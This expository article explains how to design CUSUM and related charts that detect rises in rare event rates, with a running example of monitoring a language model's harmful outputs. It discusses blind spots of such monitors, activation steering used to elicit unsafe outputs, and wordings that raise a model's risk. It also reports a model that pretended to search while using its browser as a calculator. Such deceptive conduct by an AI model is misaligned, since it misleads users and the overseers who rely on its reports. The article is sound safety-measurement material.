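# Bernoulli and Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring rare adverse event rates

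## What monitoring a rare event rate involves

Rate monitoring means watching a stream of outcomes for signs that an unwanted one has become more common. Factory inspectors track faulty wire joints, birth registries track malformations, and hospitals track deaths after surgery. The operator of a language model can track harmful responses in the same way. A monitoring chart summarizes the stream as one number, which is updated as outcomes arrive, and signals when that number crosses a threshold. On a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, the number is a running total of the evidence for a rise in the rate, and it is reset to zero whenever it would become negative.

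Rare events are hard to monitor because even large datasets contain few of them. In an invented example with round figures, an operator grades 100,000 interactions with a language model every day. Each interaction, which may be a single response or a whole conversation, is one opportunity for the unwanted outcome. In other settings the opportunity might be an operation, a birth or an inspected item. An event is an interaction in which the outcome occurs. When nothing has gone wrong, events occur at the baseline rate, p0 = 0.00001, so the operator expects one a day. The operator wants to detect quickly a doubling to the target rate, p1 = 0.00002, or two events a day, and accepts one false alarm a year on average. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimates misbehavior rates from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. At the baseline rate in the example,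 a collection of that size would contain about 13 events.

### Single outcomes and daily counts

The operator can code each event as 1 and every other interaction as 0. The simplest model of the resulting string treats the digits as independent Bernoulli trials, each with the same probability p of being 1. One day's record is then 100,000 trials, nearly all of them zeros.

Often it is handier to work with the day's total. The number of events in n Bernoulli trials follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n, times p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). When n is large and p small, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. The number of ways to pick k trials is almost n^k / k! as long as k is tiny beside n, and (1 − p)^(n − k) is almost e^(−np). Write λ for the expected count np, and the probability of k events becomes

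P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

which is the Poisson distribution. In the example λ is 1. The exact chance of a day without any event is 0.99999 to the power 100,000, or 0.367878; the Poisson formula gives 0.367879.

Le Cam, in *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution* (1960), studied this approximation for trials whose probabilities may differ. Le Cam's inequality, which *A Charlier-Parseval approach to Poisson approximation* (2008) restates, limits the error to the sum of the squared event probabilities. In the example, that sum is 100,000 × 0.00001², or 0.00001. Unequal probabilities matter in practice because some prompts are far riskier than others. Suppose 1,000 of the day's interactions each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the rest carry none. The expected count is still one, and the error is at most 0.001. A mix of risks is therefore not a problem by itself, provided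 the mix stays the same from day to day.

Dependence between events is a more serious problem. A user who finds a prompt that works and repeats it ten times produces ten events from a single failure. Daily counts then vary more than the Poisson model allows, which is called overdispersion. Woodall (2006) warned in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* that overdispersion can significantly increase the number of false alarms, and he regarded many questions about how best to adjust a chart for it as unresolved.

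Even with no such trouble, one day's count is weak evidence. A Poisson count has a standard deviation of √λ, which in the example is as large as the expected count. At the baseline rate, three or more events occur on 8% of days, or about 29 days a year. At the doubled rate, they occur on 32% of days, and 14% of days still have no events.

### False alarms against delay

The simplest alarm goes off on any day when the number of events reaches a fixed threshold. With a threshold of four, the Poisson formula gives an average of 53 days between false alarms and 7 days to detect a doubling of the event rate. With a threshold of five, the averages are 273 days and 19 days. With six, they are 1,683 days, more than four and a half years, and 60 days. Every chart has a similar setting, and changing it to make false alarms rarer also delays detection. A fair comparison of two charts therefore sets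 them to the same false-alarm rate and measures which one detects a real rise sooner.

A chart's run length is the time it runs before it signals. Run length is random, so people usually quote its mean, the average run length (ARL). Individual runs vary widely around this mean. The five-event rule has an ARL of 273 days at the baseline rate, but half of its runs at that rate end in a false alarm within about 190 days. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) compared the ARL at the baseline rate to the type I error of an ordinary statistical test, which is the chance of a false positive. They pointed out that the ARL has no customary value like the usual 5% level, because what people will accept varies so much between applications.

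The unit of the ARL is whatever the chart plots, which causes a good deal of confusion. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, noted that some writers count it in patients, others in groups of patients and others again in events. Two further measures get round this:

- ANOS, the average number of observations to signal, counts single interactions.
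- ATS, the average time to signal, is in calendar time.

For the example's limit of one false alarm a year, a chart with one point per day needs an ARL of 365, and a chart with one point per interaction needs an ARL of 36.5 million. The ANOS is 36.5 million for both, and the ATS is 365 days. If traffic doubles, the interaction-by-interaction chart keeps its ANOS while its ATS falls to half a year. Charts with one point per event need particular care, because twenty points take twenty days to collect at the baseline rate and only ten days after a doubling. (The averages also depend on whether the rise comes when the chart has just started or after it has run for a long time.)

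Woodall argued strongly for designing charts with these measures rather than the error probabilities of a one-off test. A chart that runs indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm with probability one, so a "5% chance of a false positive" has no meaning without a stated period.

### Set-up and live monitoring

All these calculations take the baseline rate as known, but it has to be estimated first. Quality engineers do this in a separate set-up phase, called Phase I, using past data to check that the rate was stable and to estimate it. In live monitoring, called Phase II, they hold the estimate fixed and test new data against it as the data arrive. According to Woodall, the CUSUM has the advantage in live monitoring for detecting a lasting shift, while methods that search a finished record for the most likely moment of change generally do much better in set-up. He also found that the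 health-care literature often did not clearly distinguish the two phases.

Steiner and colleagues split seven years of records from a British heart-surgery centre into two periods. They used the first two years, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, to model each patient's risk. Then they ran the chart on the later years, with a threshold that would give a false alarm about once in nine years. The operator in the example would have to grade more than 14 million interactions over nearly five months to see 143 events.

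Errors at this stage change the false-alarm rate. Suppose the true rate is 1.2 events a day but the operator has estimated it at 1. The five-event rule, which should give a false alarm every 273 days, will then give one every 129 days even though the rate hasn't changed. If instead the rate had already risen during the set-up period, the raised rate becomes the baseline, and the chart may not signal for years.

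### Why the ordinary percentage chart fails

The standard tool for this kind of data is the p-chart, which plots the percentage of events in each period. Its upper limit is three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the baseline, at p0 + 3√(p0(1 − p0)/n) for a period with n interactions. The choice of three is based on the normal distribution, under which a point falls above the limit about once in 741 periods, but counts of rare events are far from normally distributed. The table applies the three-sigma rule to the example with four choices of period, using Poisson probabilities. The detection times assume that the doubling starts at the beginning of a period.

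| Period | Expected events | Upper limit, in events | Events needed to signal | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 0.04 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 day | 12.5 hours |
| Day | 1 | 3.99999 | 4 | 53 days | 7 days |
| Week | 7 | 14.9 | 15 | 3.4 years | 16 days |
| 30 days | 30 | 46.4 | 47 | 33.5 years | 31 days |

The same rule gives a false alarm every day or once in about 33 years, depending on how the operator divides the data. None of the rows is close to the operator's target of one false alarm a year.

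In the hourly chart, the limit is below one event, so every event triggers an alarm. This happens whenever the expected count per period is below about 0.09. Chan, Lin and colleagues (2002), in *Cumulative probability control charts for geometric and exponential process characteristics*, listed it among the known faults of these charts and called it an overreaction to natural variation. In one of their examples, a chip factory treats each chip as a sample of 100 wire joints, and 1 joint in 10,000 is faulty. The expected count is 0.01 faulty joints per chip, so a three-sigma chart would trigger an alarm for every faulty joint.

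The daily chart is also sensitive to tiny changes in its limit. The limit is just under four events, so four events trigger a signal. The closely related c-chart, which plots counts and uses the Poisson standard deviation, has a limit of exactly four, so it needs five events to signal. This difference of 0.000015 in the limit changes the time between false alarms from 53 days to 273. The effect is large because counts are whole numbers, and when the expected count is near one, raising the threshold by one event multiplies the false-alarm interval by five or six.

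The chart's lower limit is above zero only when the expected count exceeds nine, which in the example takes more than nine days of data. With any shorter period, the chart cannot show an improvement. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with 2,193 births, 16 of them with signs of oxygen shortage. When the data are grouped into two-week periods, the lower limit and the median count are both zero. The zero median also rules out the usual checks for long runs on one side of the median.

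Longer periods solve some of this but delay detection. Neuburger and colleagues evaluated a p-chart that also signaled on suspicious runs of points, at a baseline rate of 1%. With groups of 30 patients, and so an expected count of 0.3, it gave a false alarm every 840 patients. With groups of 500, it gave one every 48,500 patients but took 1,500 patients on average to detect a doubling of the rate. With groups of 200, it gave a false alarm every 14,400 patients and took about 1,000 to detect the doubling. A CUSUM with nearly the same false-alarm interval took 750. Their lowest baseline is a thousand times the example's, so the exact gap may differ at the example's rate.

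The p-chart's remaining weakness is that its three-sigma rule tests each period separately, so it can miss evidence that appears only when counts are added across periods. Suppose five consecutive days bring 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3 events. The daily chart does not signal, because no day reaches four events. But the probability of 13 or more events in five days is about 0.002 at the baseline rate and about 0.21 at the doubled rate.

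### Where the methods came from

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for industrial inspection in 1954, and others adapted it to Poisson counts in the following decades. Some methods originated in medicine. In 1978 Chen proposed what became known as the Sets method for monitoring birth defects, which counts the births between successive malformations and signals when several of these gaps in a row are too short.

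In 1999 Reynolds and Stoumbos examined the Bernoulli CUSUM, which updates after every inspected item. They showed that it detects changes substantially faster than a p-chart on grouped items and also outperforms a CUSUM on the grouped data. By then surgeons had become interested, partly because of well-publicized cases in which high complication rates had gone unnoticed for too long. A team had applied a CUSUM to children's heart surgery in 1994, and Steiner and colleagues then adjusted the score for each patient's risk, so that taking on hard cases doesn't by itself set off the alarm. Vaccine-safety groups usually monitor a new product for a limited time. They adopted a related method, the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which fixes the total chance of a false alarm over that period.

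Language models are a recent candidate for this kind of monitoring. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), Xie argues that testing before release is not enough, because prompts, users, retrieval sources and the model itself all change after deployment. Xie proposes that the operator score each completed interaction and raise an alarm the first time a statistic built from the scores so far exceeds a threshold, which is set to control false alarms under normal conditions. A Bernoulli CUSUM fits this description, with a score of 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. An alarm might lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature.

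The article is a position piece without a worked chart, so it gives no detection times. It also challenges the Bernoulli model's weakest assumption, that outcomes are independent. Xie describes a deployed model's interactions as a dependent process, in which earlier answers shape later prompts, and would rather monitor each score conditional on what came before.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test of an alarm of this general kind on a small question-answering model, Qwen2-VL-2B. Starting at a set moment, the researchers mixed in prompts that the model could not answer correctly. Their monitor kept the false-alarm rate below its limit of 15% throughout. But a model given questions beyond its ability fails often, and each failure is new evidence, whereas the operator in the example, with 100,000 graded interactions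 a day, waits a day on average for a single event.

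## Defining the event and estimating the baseline rate

With only one event a day, small decisions about what to count have large effects. The operator has to decide what counts as one interaction, which outcomes are events, and how much of the traffic to grade. Changing any of these later changes the baseline rate, even if the model behaves as before.

Counting whole conversations instead of single responses gives a higher rate. If each response has a 1 in 100,000 risk, a conversation with twenty responses has a risk of about 1 in 5,000. The rate per conversation will also rise if users start having longer conversations, even if the risk per response stays the same. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* graded only the last response in each sampled conversation and gave rates per 100,000 responses.

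GPT-5 Thinking graded each category of misbehavior using one fixed prompt. An event was therefore anything this grader flagged, correctly or not, and a new grader requires a new baseline. When OpenAI's graders changed, the company had to recompute some older results for GPT-5 before comparing them with those of later models.

A broad definition can also hide an increase in a rarer type of event. OpenAI found that 3.7 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses gave unsafe help on self-harm and 110.2 contained disallowed sexual content. If the self-harm rate doubled, the total on a chart combining both would rise by about 3%, which no chart would detect in a reasonable time. Separate charts avoid this, although each one adds its own false alarms.

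The baseline rate may also depend on which traffic is graded. The OpenAI team left out temporary chats, employees, business customers, the API and conversations with attached files, so their rates may not hold for any of those. Grading a random sample is compatible with the Bernoulli model, so an operator with ten million interactions a day could grade 100,000 of them and match the running example. Grading only a tenth of those 100,000 would mean waiting ten times as long to collect a given number of events. To collect evidence faster on very rare failures, the OpenAI team suggests oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias. Events from such a sample carry unequal weights, so a chart built for plain zeros and ones no longer fits.

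### How rare harmful outputs are

OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories range from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 responses. The table gives the rates for six of these categories and the time an operator grading 100,000 responses a day would need to collect 100 events at the GPT-5.4 rate.

| Category | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 | Time to collect 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | 7 hours |
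| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 22 hours |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 2.6 days |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 12.3 | 8 days |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 | 22 days |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | 27 days |

The running example's baseline of 1 per 100,000 is below every GPT-5.4 rate but close to the extremism rate for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 extremism rate is based on roughly two events in about 200,000 conversations, and the GPT-5.4 extremism rate is based on about 32 events in about 700,000. The rise between the two models is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

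A study of this size can also easily miss a new problem if its rate is too low. The OpenAI team assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehavior that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 responses. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that they could be 95% confident of catching those with a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000. A new kind at the running example's baseline rate would produce seven events on average and have only a 17% chance of producing ten or more.

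An operator might also estimate the baseline from public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They drew about 100,000 conversations, had each of five OpenAI models write a new final response, and graded the responses in 19 categories. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude. The lowest rate the study could register was 0.001%, or one event in 100,000 responses, and a behavior needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For 95% of their predictions, the two differed by at most a factor of 11.

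That is impressive for such old conversations and good enough for planning how much traffic to grade, but a chart needs a far more accurate baseline, because an error of 20% already harms its performance. Regenerating responses to recent production traffic brought most predictions within a factor of two to five, but one category, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted. A chart's baseline should come from live traffic with the model that the chart will monitor.

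### The same request in different words

A single baseline rate such as 1 in 100,000 averages over requests with very different risks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

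Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so they also used importance sampling. They pushed the model toward unsafe behavior by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and sampled answers from this altered version. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They counted harmless answers as zero and averaged over all answers to estimate the original model's risk. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

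The shortcut made it practical to test 25 rewordings of nearly every request, none of them written as an attack. For one request, the estimated risk with Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. If the model in the running example had the same weakness, five users a day who happened to choose that wording would add 0.95 events a day and nearly double the rate, even though the model had not changed.

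So the baseline describes a model together with its users. Angell and colleagues' method can't estimate this baseline because it starts from a chosen list of requests and needs access to the model's weights. It can help explain a signal, though, by showing which wordings are more likely to produce the event.

### How many events the estimate needs

Suppose the operator grades n interactions and finds K events, which gives K/n as the estimate of the baseline. K has a mean of np0 and a standard deviation of about √(np0). Dividing one by the other gives the relative standard error:

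√(np0) / np0 = 1 / √(np0)

The relative standard error of the estimated baseline rate is one over the square root of the expected number of events. The number of interactions hardly matters otherwise, so 100 events in ten million interactions give about the same relative precision as 100 in ten thousand.

The standard error of the estimated rate is 20% for an expected count of 25 events, 10% for 100 and 5% for 400. In the running example, these counts take 25, 100 and 400 days. Even the 100-day estimate is fairly rough. If the operator sees exactly 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.81 to 1.22 events a day.

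For still rarer events the operator may see none, and an estimate of zero is useless because a single event would then be infinitely strong evidence of a rise. OpenAI's researchers avoided zeros by adding half an event to each count and one to the number of responses. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, recommend a Bayes estimator, both to avoid zeros and to let practitioners use what they already know. An operator might, for example, count the previous model's record as 20 events in 20 days. If the new model then produces 30 events in 40 days, the combined estimate is 50/60, or 0.83 a day, compared with 0.75 from the new data alone. How much weight to give the old record is a judgment call, and a large weight will bias the estimate toward the old rate if the new model's rate is different.

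A hundred days may also be longer than the model stays in service. OpenAI's sampling of GPT-5.1 ran from November 12 to December 9, 2025, and its sampling of GPT-5.2 began two days later. At one event a day, four weeks yield 28 events and a relative standard error of 19%.

The rate may also vary while one model is in service. OpenAI's researchers found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one model to the next, partly because of updates to system prompts. A longer set-up period reduces sampling error, but it may therefore average over several different baselines. Reading every event from the set-up period is worthwhile, and feasible with 100 events. *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts* suggests that set-up investigations can be even more informative than the live monitoring that follows.

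### What a wrong baseline does to the chart

The next table shows the effect of estimation error on a CUSUM that updates after every interaction. In every row the true baseline is one event a day. The operator has estimated a different value, tuned the chart to detect a doubling of that value, and set the threshold to give a false alarm every 365 days if the estimate were right. The last column gives the average time to detect a true rise from one event a day to two, for a chart that starts at zero when the rise begins. The figures use the Poisson approximation, which is nearly exact at this rate.

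| Estimated baseline | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% too low | 42 days | 5.8 days |
| 20% too low | 80 days | 6.8 days |
| 10% too low | 166 days | 8.1 days |
| Correct | 365 days | 9.8 days |
| 10% too high | 2.2 years | 12.2 days |
| 20% too high | 5.0 years | 15.5 days |

Each 10% error in the estimated baseline rate changes the false-alarm interval by a factor of about two, because the chart adds up small discrepancies. If the true rate is 20% above the estimate, the running total still drifts downward, but much more slowly than it should, and an ordinary chance cluster of events can push it over the threshold.

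Errors of this size are common. With a set-up period that yields 100 events on average, about one estimate in six is at least 10% too low. With 25 events, nearly one in five is at least 20% too low, and an operator who wanted one false alarm a year then gets four or five. An estimate that is too high is harder to notice because the chart gives fewer alarms.

Lee and colleagues found that estimation error affects the Bernoulli CUSUM more than a simpler chart that tests each gap between events separately. They concluded that when the baseline rate is low, the set-up sample may have to be very large, often larger than is realistic. Zhang, Megahed and Woodall reached much the same conclusion in *Exponential CUSUM Charts with Estimated Control Limits* (2014) for a CUSUM of the times between events, where estimation error affected both false alarms and detection.

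*The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* reports both the mean and the spread of the average run length across all the set-up samples that might have occurred, because the mean alone can be misleading. For a 100-day set-up period in the running example, the mean false-alarm interval is roughly 500 days, comfortably above the target, yet almost half of the possible charts fall short of 365 days. The mean is raised by a few charts that very rarely give false alarms.

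For this reason some statisticians prefer to limit the chance of ending up with a bad chart. Albers describes such a criterion in *Negative Binomial charts for monitoring high-quality processes*. If the intended average run length is 1,000, one might widen the limits until the chance of an average below 800 is 20%. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, give a general method in which the operator resamples the set-up data many times and re-estimates the baseline each time to gauge the likely error. The operator then adjusts the chart so that it meets its false-alarm target with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

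With only one rate to estimate, the operator can use a confidence limit for the same purpose. If the operator sees 100 events in 100 days, the upper 90% limit for the rate is 1.14 events a day, and the operator can build the chart as if that were the baseline. If the true rate is 1, false alarms come about every three years, and the chart takes 13 days on average to detect a rise to two events a day, compared with 10 for a chart with the correct baseline. The extra delay is modest given the protection against setting the baseline too low.

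When the set-up sample would be impractically large, Lee and colleagues suggest monitoring a continuous variable instead of the event itself. For a language model, this might be a grader's harm score, which also reflects near misses. This helps only if the score changes when the event rate changes.

### Methods that need no known baseline

Some methods skip the separate set-up phase and compare recent data with earlier data from the same stream. Bell, Gordon and Pollak (1994), in *An efficient nonparametric detection scheme and its application to surveillance*, studied a Bernoulli process with an unknown baseline. The conditional MaxSPRT, which is for monitoring over a limited period, allows for uncertainty in the historical rate.

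Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, built their method on Fisher's exact test. After each observation, they split the record at each possible change point in turn. If the rate has not changed, then given the total number of events, every way of spreading those events over the record is equally likely. The probability of finding so few events in the earlier part can therefore be calculated by counting arrangements, without knowing the baseline rate. The method takes the split with the strongest evidence of a change, after some smoothing, and signals if that evidence exceeds a threshold.

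In the running example, 20 events in the last ten days are strong evidence of an increase if the baseline is known, but weak evidence if it must be estimated from only a few earlier days. If the operator knows that the baseline is one event a day, the probability of 20 or more events in ten days is 0.3%. Suppose instead that the operator knows only that there were 30 events in the 30 days before. If the rate has not changed, each of the 50 events had a one-in-four chance of falling in the last ten days, and the probability that 20 or more did is 1.4%. With only five earlier days and five earlier events, that probability is 11%.

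Simulations by Ross and colleagues follow this pattern. They raised an event probability from 10% to 20%. When the change came after 300 observations, or about 30 events, their method took 56 observations on average to detect it, while a CUSUM with the correct rates took 44. When the change came after only 50 observations, their method took 163 on average and the CUSUM again took 44.

They also ran a CUSUM with both rates set 0.1 too high, and it needed 497 observations. They call this error small, but at a baseline of 10% it means assuming twice the true rate, so the comparison is rather unfair to the CUSUM.

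None of the detection tests used a baseline below 10%. The thresholds come from simulated streams with an event probability of 50%, which is the worst case for false alarms, and the method becomes more conservative as events get rarer. When it was set to give a false alarm every 500 observations, it gave one about every 1,000 at a baseline of 1%. A baseline of 1 in 100,000 would require new simulations to set the thresholds.

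Such a method seems most useful in the first weeks after a release, when the operator has no baseline and would otherwise have no chart. Even then it detects a slow rise poorly, because the early part of the rise becomes part of the record used for comparison.

### Checking that outcomes are independent

So far the calculations have assumed that one event does not make another more likely. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, worked out what happens when this is slightly wrong. In their model, the chance of an event depends on whether the previous interaction was one. The long-run rate p stays the same, and a correlation ρ between successive outcomes sets the strength of the link. The chance of an event right after another is then

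p + ρ(1 − p)

With a baseline of 1% and a correlation of 0.05 between successive interactions, an event raises the chance of another event in the next interaction from 1% to 6%. This correlation cut the average number of interactions between false alarms on a Bernoulli CUSUM from about 29,250 to 18,460. A correlation of 0.2 cut it to about 7,000. At a baseline of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.05 cut it from 50,760 to 33,860.

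When p is tiny, the formula gives a chance of almost exactly ρ, so a correlation of 0.05 means that about one event in twenty is followed directly by another. In the running example, that correlation would shorten the time between false alarms by about a third, from 365 days to about 240. Mousavi and Reynolds found a similar reduction at much higher rates.

This kind of dependence is easy to check at such a low rate. Among 100 independent events, the expected number followed by another event in the next interaction is 0.001, so even one such pair is suspicious. If the correlation were 0.05, the operator would expect five pairs, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.6%.

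Checking the correlation between successive outcomes misses the clusters that matter most for a busy language model. Thousands of people use the model at once, so consecutive log entries seldom come from the same person. When one user keeps repeating a successful prompt, thousands of other interactions may separate the resulting events. The correlation is then near zero, even though the events are strongly dependent.

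Comparing the variance of the daily counts with their mean can show whether events are clustered. For independent events, the ratio of variance to mean is close to 1, and over 100 days it will usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.3. If half of all events came in bursts of ten within a day, the ratio would be about 5.5. Sorting the events by user and by prompt will often show where the bursts come from.

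The simplest remedy is to redefine the event, for instance by counting at most one per user per day. Light random sampling also helps. If the operator grades a random 1% of all traffic, the sample will include at least one event from a burst of ten about 10% of the time, and more than one only 0.4% of the time.

Mousavi and Reynolds instead changed the score the CUSUM gives each outcome. With a baseline of 0.1%, a target rate of 0.4% and a correlation of 0.05, an event after a non-event adds 1.39 to the running total, while an event directly after another adds only 0.05. Their chart therefore comes close to counting each cluster once. With a correlation of 0.2 and both charts set to the same false-alarm rate, it detected the fourfold rise after an average of 1,530 interactions, compared with 1,940 for the ordinary Bernoulli CUSUM.

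## Building a Bernoulli CUSUM

Once the operator has a baseline rate and has checked that events are roughly independent, building the chart takes only a little arithmetic. The Bernoulli CUSUM gives every interaction a score, large and positive for an event and very slightly negative otherwise, and keeps a running total of these scores.

### Scoring each interaction

The score measures how strongly an outcome favors the target rate over the baseline rate. In the running example, an event has a probability of 0.00002 at the target rate and 0.00001 at the baseline rate, so it is twice as probable if the rate has doubled. The score is the logarithm of this ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio. Probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add, and a running total of scores gives the evidence from all the outcomes together. The two possible scores are

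- for an event, ln(p1 / p0)
- for any other interaction, ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))

In the running example, these are 0.693 and −0.00001, so it takes about 69,000 harmless interactions to cancel one event. On an average day at the baseline rate, one event adds 0.693 and the harmless interactions subtract 1, so the total falls by 0.307. At the doubled rate, two events add 1.386 and the total rises by 0.386 a day.

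If L is the score of interaction t, the CUSUM after that interaction is

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + L), starting from C(0) = 0

The reset at zero stops the chart from accumulating a negative total while the rate is at baseline. After 100 days at the baseline rate, a plain sum of the scores would be about −31 on average. If the rate then doubled, the sum would take about 80 days just to climb back to zero. With the reset, the chart signals about ten days after the rise begins, on average, even if it is at zero when the rise begins.

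The reset also lets the operator check every possible starting point for a rise while storing a single number. Since the operator doesn't know when a rise might have begun, they could in principle add up the scores from every possible starting point and keep the largest total. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CUSUM equals this largest total, or zero if every total is negative.

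### The reference value

Most of the literature on quality control uses a rescaled version, in which each event adds 1. Dividing both scores by the difference between them gives

B(t) = max(0, B(t − 1) + X − k)

where X is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, and the reference value k is

k = −ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)) / ln(p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1)))

The chart signals when B reaches the threshold h. Rescaling changes the units but not the moment of the signal.

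The total tends to rise if the event probability is above the reference value k and to fall back to zero if it is below. In the running example, k is 1.44 per 100,000, between the baseline of 1 and the target of 2.

Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999), in *A CUSUM chart for monitoring a proportion when inspecting continuously*, introduced this chart and computed its properties exactly. The exact calculation requires k to equal 1/m for some whole number m. Every possible value of the chart is then a multiple of 1/m, so only finitely many lie below the threshold. From each one, the chart can move to only two values, one after an event and one after a non-event, so a computer can solve for the average time to a signal. Mousavi and Reynolds explain that a very slight change to the target rate is enough to make 1/k a whole number. Multiplying everything by m also leaves only integers to add, so rounding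 errors don't accumulate in a long-running program.

The table applies the formulas to a standard textbook design and to the running example. The textbook run lengths are exact values from Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*. The run lengths for the running example use the Poisson approximation. Both charts start at zero.

| | Textbook design | Running example |
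|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Target rate | 2.5 in 100 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Log-likelihood ratio, event | 0.916 | 0.693 |
| Log-likelihood ratio, non-event | −0.0153 | −0.0000100 |
| 1/k before rounding | 61.02 | 69,314.7 |
| m | 61 | 69,315 |
| Threshold h | 320/61, or 5.25 | 6.55 |
| Average interactions between false alarms | 29,249 | 36.5 million |
| Average interactions to detect the target rate | 527 | 980,000 |

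In the textbook design, rounding 61.02 to 61 amounts to raising the target rate from 0.025 to about 0.02501. In whole numbers, an event adds 60, any other item subtracts 1, and the chart signals at 320. In the running example, an event adds 69,314, any other interaction subtracts 1, and the chart signals at about 453,800.

The two designs are much closer when measured in events. The textbook chart gives a false alarm about once every 292 events at the baseline rate and takes 13 events on average to detect the target rate. The running example's chart gives a false alarm about once every 365 events and takes 20 to detect its target rate. It takes longer mainly because its target is a doubling of the baseline rate, which is harder to detect than the textbook chart's 2.5-fold increase.

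Because the threshold can change only in steps of 1/m, the operator can't match every false-alarm target exactly. Ross and colleagues found this a nuisance at the high event rates they studied. Raising the threshold by one step lengthens the average time between false alarms by a little over 1.5% in the textbook design, but adds only about five minutes to the 365-day average in the running example.

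### Following the chart through a few events

In the running example, a lone event raises the total from zero to 1, and the total returns to zero after 69,315 more interactions, or 16.6 hours. The total therefore builds up across events only when they are closer together than this on average. The next table shows an invented sequence of six events.

| Event | Interactions since the previous event | Total just before | Total just after |
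|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 (since the start) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 110,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 45,000 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 1.85 | 2.85 |
| 6 | 95,000 | 1.48 | 2.48 |

The second event came so long after the first that the total had already returned to zero. The next three came in quick succession and raised the total to 2.85, but it then fell during the long gap before the sixth event by more than that event added. The six events occurred over 365,000 interactions, a rate of 1.6 events a day, and the total is still far below the threshold of 6.55.

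The daily percentage chart missed the five days with 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3 events. If each day's events are evenly spaced and the CUSUM starts at zero, it reaches 6.51 at the thirteenth event, just short of the threshold. It then signals at the fourteenth event if that follows within about 66,600 interactions, or 16 hours.

The threshold can also be read as a set of rules about clusters of events. The total just after an event is at least the number of events in any stretch ending with that event, minus the length of the stretch divided by 69,315. The chart therefore signals if there are seven events within 7.5 hours, eight within a day, 12 within 3.8 days or 20 within 9.3 days. The CUSUM applies all of these rules together, whereas a simple count-per-day rule can match only one.

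### What the CUSUM is optimal for

Page proposed the CUSUM on intuitive grounds. Later proofs showed that it is optimal when charts are judged by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay after the rate rises at the least favorable moment, following the least favorable sequence of outcomes. For a CUSUM, the worst history leaves the total at zero, so the worst-case delay in the running example is 9.8 days, the average delay for a chart that starts at zero when the rate doubles.

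Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that the CUSUM minimizes the worst-case delay at the target rate in the limit as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved this without the limit, so any method with a shorter worst-case delay at that rate must give false alarms more often than the CUSUM.

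The stronger result matters here because the running example is far from the limit. Xie and colleagues give a threshold that is optimal in Lorden's sense, which is the logarithm of the intended average number of interactions between false alarms. For 36.5 million interactions, that threshold is 17.4 on the log-likelihood scale, compared with 4.54 in the running example. With the higher threshold, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 400,000 years and take 43 days to detect a doubling. An operator who used the limiting formula to set the threshold would therefore detect the doubling more than a month later than with the running example's threshold, in exchange for far fewer false alarms than intended.

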